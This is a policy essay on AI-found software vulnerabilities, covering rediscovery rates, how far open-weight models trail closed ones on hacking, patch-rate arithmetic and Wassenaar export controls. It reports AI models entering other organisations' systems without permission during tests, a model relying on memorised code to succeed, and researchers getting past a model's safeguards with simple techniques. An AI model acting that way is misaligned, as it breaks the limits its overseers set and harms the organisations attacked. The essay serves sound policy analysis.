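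Cheap AI tools may give prosecutors more cases. If a working exploit costs $2,000 and no longer takes an expert to produce, more of the people who try to use one will be amateurs, and some of them will be careless and live in countries with working courts. Fear of prison probably deters amateurs more than it deters a military unit.

Criminal law is poorly suited to accidents. The main American statute on computer intrusion mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three more cases, going back to April, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Civil liability suits such harm better, because a company that must pay for the damage has a reason to build better test environments whether or not anyone intended a break-in.

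## Does repairing a flaw take it away from attackers?

Once every hospital has patched the X-ray program, nobody can steal records through the missing check. How much that helps depends on what attackers would have done without the repair. The repair prevented a theft if a thief was about to find the missing check, but if thieves were going to use another flaw anyway, the hospitals spent a week patching and are about as exposed as before.

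*Rediscovery* means that someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already knows about. The more often this happens, the stronger the case for repairing flaws rather than letting spy agencies keep them secret. Researchers have been trying to measure rediscovery for more than twenty years, and their estimates range from almost none to about one flaw in five.

### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

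Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. If a researcher who alone knows about the missing check tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from it, and they break into the hospitals that haven't installed it. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case the hospitals suffer secret attacks until somebody notices, and then the public attacks once the patch comes out.

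So telling the vendor reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*S* + *A*) > *A*

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, *S* is the harm from secret attacks, and *A* is the harm from attacks after the announcement. If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, *p* has to be more than one half.

Rescorla estimated *p* indirectly, by checking whether searchers found fewer flaws in software as it aged, as they should if they are using up a limited stock. He dated 1,391 vulnerabilities by the release of the earliest version they affected. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even when he pooled all the data, which exaggerated any decline, the stock took about two and a half years to halve. He couldn't rule out a supply so large that finding flaws didn't noticeably reduce it. In that case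 *p* would be close to zero, and publishing would nearly always do harm.

This depends on searchers finding flaws in random order, which Rescorla assumed because he needed it for the calculation. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment tested the conclusion more directly by looking for flaws that two people had reported independently. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Ozment used published reports and emails to check whether finders who shared a credit had worked separately, and in 14 cases, or 7.7%, they had. The true figure was probably higher, because Microsoft usually produced a patch within three months and nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw once it is patched.

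He also traced every known vulnerability in version 2.2 of OpenBSD through the history of its code. Searchers had found 39 in 30 months, and two statistical models that fitted the data put the number left at only about four and about eleven. Ozment later told readers to rely instead on a larger study he wrote with Stuart Schechter, in which the rate of discovery still declined, but later and more slowly. He had picked OpenBSD because it was a favourable case. Its developers audit their code heavily and most of it doesn't change much between versions, so a limited stock of vulnerabilities there is weak evidence about Windows.

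### RAND and Harvard

Ozment and Rescorla had data only on flaws that people had reported. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected from 2002 to 2016, and checked whether anyone else had since made the underlying flaws public. Assuming the group discarded exploits for publicly known flaws once a year, it lost 5.76% of its collection to outside discovery in the median year. The figure was 0.87% if the group did this every 90 days, and 40% if all 14 years were treated as one period. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

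The average life and the yearly death rate are less consistent than they seem. If exploits die at a steady rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13% die each year, more than twice the median of 5.76%. Part of the gap presumably arises because the yearly figures varied a lot, and a few years with many deaths barely change a median. The average life is also based on only the 127 exploits with good dates. People usually quote the 5.7%, which is the low end of what this collection supports.

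A few months later, in the Harvard paper *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four widely used products. They treated a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it.

| Product | Years | Flaws | Reported twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
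| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

Across all four, the rediscovery rate was 12.7%. These are corrected figures. The paper's first version, in July 2017, had higher rates for the two browsers because some of Chrome's "duplicates" were Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues also suggested there that rediscovery of flaws the NSA was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed that estimate in the October revision and wrote that nobody outside government knows enough about the NSA's flaws to support one.

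### Why the estimates differ

The two 2017 papers measured overlap between different groups. The RAND figure is the overlap between the flaws known to one skilled private group and those known to the public, while the Harvard figure is the overlap among people who report flaws to vendors. Private exploit developers have reasons to look where others don't. Some told Ablon and Bogart that they took pride in never using automated tools, and one researcher had "never cursed a bug bounty" for spoiling their plans. People looking for rewards mostly pursue the same ones with similar tools.

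Neither paper measured the overlap that matters most to a government, between its secret flaws and a rival's. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study is about flaws becoming public, and an adversary who finds one may tell nobody. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret collections could be higher than the one they measured, because both sides want the same kinds of flaw, or lower, because a team with a few ways into a product often stops looking for more.

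Herr and colleagues could also count a second report only if it arrived before the patch, which might come within weeks. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month. If unfixed flaws had kept being reported again at that rate, 58% would have had a second report within a year. The real figure is probably much lower, because many early collisions have a common cause, such as a new tool or a batch of new code that everyone is looking at. But some flaws are found again much later. One of Ozment's Microsoft cases was first reported in spring 2002 and again in August 2004. The Harvard rates are therefore probably too low for flaws that an agency keeps open for years, though this applies only to the sort of flaw that people report to vendors.

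The OpenSSL figure is even weaker because it rests on two duplicates, and the project's records omit one of the two teams that independently found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

Some people in the exploit trade thought RAND's exploits lasted suspiciously long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law-enforcement customer. He put the average life nearer one year and the maximum at three. Ablon and Bogart's own data gave this some support, since exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. A government that buys on the open market may therefore hold exploits with shorter lives than the RAND average suggests.

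### What a yearly rate means for a secret

If a secret flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery every year, the chance that it is still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The half-life, the time by which someone else will have found half of such flaws, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*).

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Half-life | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | about 12 years | 75% |
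| 15% | 4.3 years | 44% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 50% | 1 year | 3% |

Rescorla's inequality gives different results with these rates for an agency that plans to keep a flaw for five years. At 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery is about 25%, so disclosure reduces the expected harm only if secret attacks would do more than about three times the damage of public ones. At 20% a year, the chance is about 67%, and disclosure is better even if secret attacks would do only half as much damage. Two officials who agreed about everything else in a case could therefore reach opposite decisions if one used RAND's estimate and the other used Harvard's.

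The calculation overstates the benefit of disclosure by treating everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker, when many would report it. It also understates the risk of secrecy, because the half-lives cover only rediscovery, not leaks. The NSA lost EternalBlue to a leak after more than five years. At RAND's rate, there was a 75% chance that nobody else would have found the flaw in that time.

### How many flaws are left

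Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a program. Suppose defenders find 200 flaws, attackers find 50, and 10 are on both lists. Defenders have then found 20% of the attackers' flaws. If they have also found 20% of all the flaws, the program has about 1,000.

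In this example, patching all 200 takes away a fifth of the attackers' collection and leaves them 40 flaws they can still use. It also removes a fifth of the flaws they could have found later. To take away 90% of the collection, defenders would have to find and patch about 900 of the 1,000 flaws.

The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two sides search independently, but neither is true in practice. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both sides tend to find those first. Ozment lists other reasons why people find the same flaws, including similar tools, a newly invented type of attack that everyone tries at once, and products with only a small part worth attacking. Ablon and Bogart heard that once somebody publishes a flaw, other researchers start searching the same piece of code. These effects raise the overlap and make the pool of flaws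 look smaller than it is.

The error can be large. Suppose the program has 10,000 flaws, of which 500 are easy to find. Defenders find 200 of the easy ones, and attackers find 25 easy flaws and 25 hard ones. On average, 10 of the attackers' flaws will also be on the defenders' list, so the formula still gives 1,000, a tenth of the true number. The defenders could then repair all the easy flaws and think they were halfway done when 9,500 flaws remained.

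The bias goes the other way when attackers deliberately avoid the places defenders search, because the overlap is then small and the pool looks larger than it is. The best private exploit teams probably do this, which is one reason to be careful about concluding from RAND's 5.7% that the supply of flaws is nearly endless. Ablon and Bogart thought low overlap could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find.

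One kind of searcher can also run out of flaws it is able to find while many remain that another kind could find. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was 27 years old, so somebody had added it soon after the version that Ozment studied. Ozment's later dissertation also showed the rate of finds in OpenBSD falling. The decline that he and the models described was real, but it was partly because the people searching had found what they were able to find.

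### What AI changes

If attackers and defenders use the same model, they should find many of the same flaws. Linux maintainers started to notice this early this year. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer on the kernel's security list, who said the list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, the list now also received reports of the same bug from two people, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before".

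The kernel's maintainers have since changed their rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. In May, a second discovery forced developers to disclose a Linux flaw earlier than planned, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. The flaw let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

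The complaint is not limited to Linux. The CVE Program, which runs the public register of vulnerabilities, heard it from companies at a forum in July. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that firms find flaws internally and then receive reports of the same ones from outsiders months later (CVE Program, 2026). This kind of overlap makes repair worthwhile, since the outsider could have been a criminal.

None of these people counted duplicates as a share of all reports, so nobody can compare the 2026 evidence with the 12.7% from 2017. Some of the duplication is also less significant than it sounds, because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent to the private Linux list, and maintainers spent time pointing them to fixes that were weeks old. Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things" (TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*). This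 shows that people who report AI-found bugs find some of the same ones, but not how often a Chinese or American agency with its own tools finds them too.

For flaws within a model's reach, though, whether a rival finds the same flaw may come to depend mostly on money. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. If only one run in a thousand finds a given flaw, a rival with the same model has a 10% chance of finding it in 100 runs, which cost about $2,000. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 runs and to over 99% with 5,000 runs, which cost about $100,000. A state or a successful criminal gang could afford that for every program it cared about. The old half-life estimates reflect a time when skilled people were scarce and had other things to do.

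It is harder to tell whether defenders can use up the supply of flaws. A clean test would be to scan one unchanged program repeatedly with the same model and measure how quickly new findings decline. The evidence we have is less direct. Mythos Preview found almost nothing in cURL, which suggests that few flaws it can detect remain there. But it found 271 flaws in Firefox after an earlier Claude model had already searched part of the browser. It seems likely that each model can find a limited set of flaws, that defenders can fix most of that set in a program they care about, and that the next model can then find a larger set. Programmers also keep adding flaws. One of Ozment's models gave an estimate of about 0.15 new flaws for every repair, even in a project famous for being careful.

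### Which side this helps

High overlap between the flaws that different searchers find supports the case for repair, and the evidence of overlap is strongest for ordinary software that anyone can search with a public model. Hospitals mostly run software like that, and the criminals who rob them don't need rarer flaws, so patching the X-ray program probably does take a usable flaw away from them. The case is weaker for the hardest targets, such as an up-to-date phone, where expert teams may still find flaws that nobody else does. The best data on those teams ends in 2016.

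High overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find also supports a temporary restriction on AI models, because the flaws defenders repaired during the delay would mostly be the ones attackers later found with an equally good model. If there are so many flaws that two users of the same model seldom find the same one, a head start would take almost none of them away from attackers, and delay alone would be a poor reason for restriction. Supporters of controls would then have to argue for keeping the model from attackers permanently, which is much harder. The case for repair would also be weaker, and the money would be better spent on separating hospital networks and rewriting old code, which helps regardless of which flaw an attacker has.

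If an agency wants to keep a flaw secret but found it with a model that other people can use, it should assume that others have found the flaw or soon will. At RAND's rate, someone else would find about one in 17 secret flaws between the yearly reviews of the American equities process. If AI has cut the half-life to six months, someone else would find three in four.

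## How long does a restricted capability stay scarce?

Withholding an AI model gives defenders a head start only until somebody else offers attackers an equally good one. OpenAI came fairly close to matching Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, but it can still block dangerous requests and close accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid those controls has to wait for a good enough open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the model's refusals easily. After a good enough open-weight model is out, no government can make the capability scarce again.

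Researchers measure how long a capability stays scarce by matching an open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well on the same tests, then counting the months between their release dates. The result describes past models, so it may be a poor guide to how long an unusually strong new model will stay ahead.

### Measured lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and another closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its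 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. It warned that the estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

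A month later the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the test built on old Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of its ten attempts it took over the whole network, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. The lag was therefore about three months for taking over the network once and longer for doing it reliably, while in building browser exploits Kimi K3 hadn't caught up at all.

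The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which a criminal with a normal account can't do, so the gap for that criminal was smaller than the one they measured.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has its own decision to defend. In their tests, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

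Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a less dramatic estimate. It uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both accounts can be right if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less often.

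A test by the security company Irregular fits that reading. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded at those three every time, its average would be 23%. Epoch AI's June review gave Mythos Preview 29% on the same tests.

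The most practical test came in October, when Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the current version of Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The resulting web page would have read files from any visitor's computer. No provider's safeguards intervened. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, without success.

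The researchers describe the attacker they imitated as unsophisticated, which seems to understate what the attack required, since they spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials before an attack on Firefox cost $1,000. A criminal would also have to pay for that preparation or obtain someone else's. The researchers also assumed that Firefox's defences would not change, and Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the most recent attacks depended on. However, they attacked a real browser with its defences on, whereas Anthropic's April test of Mythos Preview left out Firefox's outer defences.

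### What a harness adds

Restricting the newest model does less to keep a capability scarce if people can get similar results from an older one by improving its harness, the software around it. Aspen Digital cites Niels Provos, a security engineer who replicated some of Mythos Preview's findings using a harness with two commercially available models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. It also cites AISLE's claim that widely available models in a harness can match or exceed Mythos on some open-source code. In June, AISLE claimed to be outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

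How much these results mean depends on what the model had to do. Suppose the X-ray program has 400 files. If somebody gives a small model the file with the missing check and asks whether anything is wrong, it might well say yes. But if the model has to go through all 400 and raises a false alarm on one in ten, the company's programmers have to check about 40 false reports along with the real one. AISLE's demonstration with the flaws that Anthropic had showcased was much closer to the first, easier task.

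A replication with a full search is better evidence, but it is still easier than the original search because whoever runs it knows there is something to find and can stop once they find it. Models can also look more capable when they remember the code they are searching. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memory of the code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. It had seen closed models rely on memory too. Such memory wouldn't help much with the hospital program, whose code was never public.

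A harness can also filter out some false alarms by having the model try to trigger each flaw before reporting it. This probably explains why older models do so well at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding them lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. It noted in June that no public test of finding flaws in source code was hard enough to separate the best models, so nobody has measured how much of the gap a harness closes.

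There is only weak evidence that a harness can make up for a weaker model in building exploits. Only one rival model improved on ExploitBench when given a proprietary harness, and it still finished far behind Mythos Preview.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The government institutes don't have that interest, but they have mostly compared models in a standard setup, without much of what a determined attacker would add.

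### Chips and copying

People who expect the lead to last usually point to computing power. Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive model needs. The lag in hacking also seems longer than the lag in general ability, which Epoch AI put at about four months in the first part of 2026.

GLM-5.3 counts against this argument. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by two months, and Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop exploits at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Further training also uses a lot of computing,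 but a chip shortage that slows the building of bigger base models evidently doesn't prevent a jump like this one.

A shortage of chips also does little to stop people from using a finished model. AISI estimated that one run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it resembled. The shortage would limit a large country's spy agency trying to search thousands of programs at once, but not a gang trying to attack one hospital.

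Developers can also catch up through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A rival can get round a restriction this way because it needs only enough of the restricted model's output, not its weights. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at building exploits. This makes sense if the models being copied refuse to write exploits, since a model trained on their answers would learn general programming but very little about attacks.

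If so, limiting who can use a model also slows its imitators, a benefit that advocates of capability controls could emphasize more. But the explanation is unproven, and Moonshot may just have put less effort into exploits. Imitators may also be able to start by copying only the programming skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding security flaws, according to Axios, and any developer with a good programming model can try the same.

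### What six months buys

Suppose a restricted model has a lead of six months, and defenders know of 1,000 severe flaws on the first day. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws every month, 900 are left after one month, 810 after two and 531 after six. They have closed 47% before their rivals catch up. In general, the share closed is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

where *r* is the share of the remaining flaws fixed each month and *L* is the lead in months.

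| Fixed each month | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 40% | 78% | 95% | over 99% |

Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers give some idea of which row is realistic. The November totals imply a patch rate of about 4% a month for flaws of all severities, if the reports went out steadily over seven months. The May totals for severe flaws suggest close to 20% a month if reporting began in April, but they leave out confirmed severe flaws Anthropic hadn't yet reported, and the easiest repairs probably came early. A company fixing its own product can patch flaws much faster than either rate, as Mozilla did.

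The table tracks flaws only until somebody writes a patch, but hospitals still have to install it. If maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and 40% of the machines still lacking a patch get it each month, only about a third of the exposure is gone after six months, instead of 47%. The median repair time of 43 days for flaws that CISA lists as under attack implies roughly that 40% pace, which may be optimistic for a hospital with one overworked technician. The example also assumes that attackers would have found the same flaws, which is likelier for ordinary software than for phones.

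Doubling the repair rate has about the same effect as doubling the lead. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining known flaws each month, extending the lead from six months to 12 raises the share fixed from 47% to 72%, and doubling the repair rate instead raises it to 74%. The American government can pay for repairs, but it can't make Z.ai wait. Z.ai's two-week delay would have let defenders fix about a tenth of the known flaws at a repair rate of 20% a month, and about 2% at 4% a month.

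### When waiting helps

A lead helps only the defenders who can use the restricted model or who get reports from people using it. If nobody runs Mythos Preview on the X-ray program, the program's maker and the thieves will both start searching on the day an equally good open-weight model appears. The maker is then no worse off than if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and has at least had some warning.

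A software maker is worse off if the restriction outlasts the developer's lead over downloadable models. Thieves can then run GLM-5.3 without any filter, while the maker's programmers get refusals from an American model when they ask it to prove that a flaw is real. Hugging Face got around such refusals in July by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but it has many AI engineers. A small firm that makes hospital software may not know how to do that, or may be unwilling to trust a Chinese model with its code. The restriction then mainly delays defenders, and the developer should relax it for abilities that anyone can already download.

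A restriction can still be worthwhile for abilities that remain scarce. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, and the only models AISI has so far reported taking over Zero Energy, its better-defended network, are GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Against targets like these, a few months' lead over open-weight models matters a lot. Companies that make browsers and phone software also have paid engineers and automatic updates, so they are likely to be in the lower rows of the table and can get a lot done in those months.

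Hospitals benefit less from a lead. Kimi K3 has already taken over a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts when given initial access, and anything learned from the newest models reaches hospitals slowly.

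## Wassenaar: export controls on hacking tools and know-how

Governments began restricting hacking tools before any AI model could find a software flaw. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require licences for selling abroad the systems that build and deliver certain exploits, and for passing on the know-how to develop them, but not for the exploits themselves. The controls have applied in the European Union since January 2015, making them the longest trial so far of regulating capability instead of individual exploits.

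### A voluntary agreement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, its founders agreed on it in December 1995. It now has 42 members, including the United States, nearly all of the EU, India and Russia, but not China or Israel. The members maintain one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, software and technology, and each promises to control exports of everything on both lists.

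No international body can enforce that promise. Changes to the lists need the consent of every participating state, and a control binds a company only once its government has written it into law. The EU does this for all its members through a single regulation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), at least 22 other states, including Israel, apply the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it. The guide also notes that governments interpret the same entry differently and demand different amounts of evidence before they refuse a licence.

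Wassenaar members added hacking tools to their control list because of spyware sales to repressive governments. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, reports showed that Western companies had sold surveillance equipment to governments accused of serious human rights abuses. The French company Amesys had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. In Bahrain, FinFisher spyware had allegedly been used against 77 computers, including those of human rights lawyers and opposition politicians. France then backed a new entry for internet monitoring systems and Britain led the work on one for spyware, according to *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) by Privacy International, a London campaign group that supported both.

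### What the 2013 text covers

The spyware entry depends on the term *intrusion software*. This means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely, such as a sandbox. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from a device, or change the data on it
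- change the path that a program normally follows, so that it runs instructions from outside

The definition excludes debuggers, tools for taking programs apart to study them, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

Most exploits for an up-to-date phone would count as intrusion software, because they have to defeat the phone's defences. An exploit for the missing check in the hospital program probably wouldn't. It requests a file and the server sends it, so it has no sandbox to escape, and a login check isn't a technique for running code safely. The definition therefore probably excludes exploits for some of the flaws that are easiest to use against hospitals.

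The states listed equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, the software used to develop those systems, and "technology", meaning know-how, for developing intrusion software. They did not list intrusion software itself. A spyware company therefore needs a licence to export the console a police force uses to infect and control phones, but not to export the program installed on the victim's phone.

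British officials, who had helped draft the text, told Privacy International that it deliberately left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. Controlling it would have stopped researchers from sending one another samples of malicious code, and anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have needed an export licence.

General notes that apply to the whole dual-use list exempt anything in the public domain, basic scientific research, and software that anyone can buy in an ordinary shop. A freely available hacking tool is therefore exempt no matter how dangerous it is, while a similar commercial product may need a licence.

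### The American proposal of 2015

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls on dual-use goods, published its version in May 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* sets out the main terms:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada.
- Almost the only exception was for exports to the US government or on its behalf. A company would need a licence even to send a tool to its own foreign office.
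- Officials would look favourably on exports to most foreign branches of American companies, to business partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.
- They would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine while keeping the intruder's privileged access.)
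- They could ask to see the source code.

BIS read the Wassenaar entries as covering systems for *penetration testing*, in which a company has its own network attacked to find the weak points. It said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS estimated that each application would take 58 minutes, and it admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business.

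Researchers took this to mean that they would need a licence to discuss their work with foreigners. BIS replied with 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which described much narrower controls than the proposal had. BIS confirmed that nobody would need a licence to export an exploit, including a zero-day, or information about how to search for a flaw or what caused it. Exporters would need a licence for unpublished information on developing intrusion software, such as how to make an exploit reliably defeat a machine's protections.

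Oddly, a broker could have sent a zero-day to a customer abroad without a licence, as long as no private instructions for developing it were included, but a company selling a testing kit to a foreign bank would have needed one. If the kit contained a zero-day, BIS would have presumed that the kit was "offensive by design" and probably refused the licence.

### Reporting a flaw to a vendor abroad

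Suppose the maker of the X-ray program is in Germany, and a researcher in the United States finds a second flaw in it. A malformed image can make the program run a stranger's instructions, but only if the exploit gets past the operating system's protections, so the exploit is intrusion software. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College who sent BIS a comment on the proposal, quoted the official answers that settle this case.

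| What she sends the German company | Licence needed under the 2015 proposal? |
|---|---|
| A description of the flaw and its cause | No |
| Working exploit code | No |
| Her method for making the exploit reliable, which she and the company intend to publish | No |
| The same method, which they intend to keep private | Yes |
| A commercial tool specially designed to build or deliver such exploits | Yes |

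Whether she needed a licence therefore depended on whether she meant to publish. That is a reasonable way to protect open research, but it works badly for the disclosures that most need care. If hospitals will take a year to install the patch, the company has a good reason to keep the method private, but doing so triggered the licence requirement.

A researcher could leave the method out and send the vendor only the exploit. Bratus objected that the vendor would then have to rediscover what she already knew, and might block her particular exploit without repairing the underlying flaw. Most vendors also give low priority to flaws that attackers can't exploit reliably, so the information BIS wanted to require a license for was often what led vendors to fix a flaw.

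Export controls could still have applied if the vendor had been in the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is a *deemed export*, which the law treats like sending it abroad. Vendors often receive reports at a shared email address, and a researcher can't tell who reads it. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes an industry comment that a duty to check could disrupt the whole system of reporting.

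### The objections

The licence requirement for tools worried security companies as much as the one for know-how, because many defensive products do what the text describes. Bratus gave several examples. Analysts run captured malware in a sealed environment and communicate with it to learn how it behaves. Cisco had released a tool that exploited a flaw in a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files. Some firms sell updates for industrial software that its maker has abandoned, and their installers have to bypass the program's protections against tampering. These updates, one of the few remedies for machines that nobody else will patch, would have needed a licence.

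Bratus also named automatic exploit generators, programs that search code for flaws and write an exploit to prove that each is real. Companies shared this research with universities under confidentiality agreements, so it would not have qualified as published. He argued that controlling automation would favour attackers, because defenders depend on it more to protect thousands of machines at once. That was a guess in 2015, but the British officials and Anthropic researchers who worry that AI will help attackers first are arguing about the same question.

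The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, criticized the distinction between research and trade, arguing that the only difference between an academic proof of concept and a zero-day for sale is the price tag (EFF, 2015). It also thought the Wassenaar text was too broad even without the American additions.

Companies that sold testing tools expected to lose business. Dave Aitel, then the chief executive of Immunity, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Industry warns proposed arms export rule will thwart basic cyberdefenses*) that about 30% of its sales were foreign and that some firms might have to move to a less restrictive country. He said that in over a decade he had heard of one attack using Immunity's Swarm and one case involving its Canvas. He had an interest in reporting few abuses, and a seller rarely learns how every customer uses its product, but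 nobody seems to have produced a long list of abuses.

Licensing delays were a problem even if BIS approved every application. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security, gave Bratus the example of a multinational whose foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters has the right tool but needs a licence to send it, and criminals exploit the flaw while the application is pending. Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, feared that licences would take three months or more, which would use up the 90 days customarily allowed for fixing a flaw.

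She thought the uncertainty would do the most damage. A single export without the right licence could mean 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a cautious researcher would probably stay silent in a doubtful case instead of hiring a lawyer.

### The defence

Privacy International argued that researchers had misread the Wassenaar text but had read the American draft correctly. Britain had applied the same 2013 wording since January 2015, and its officials had said that nobody needed a licence to report a vulnerability, export a zero-day or use a fuzzer. BIS officials told Privacy International that they did not want to control exploits either. They expected the entry for internet monitoring to cover five or six American systems, and their first review had found only a handful of products that the spyware entry would newly control.

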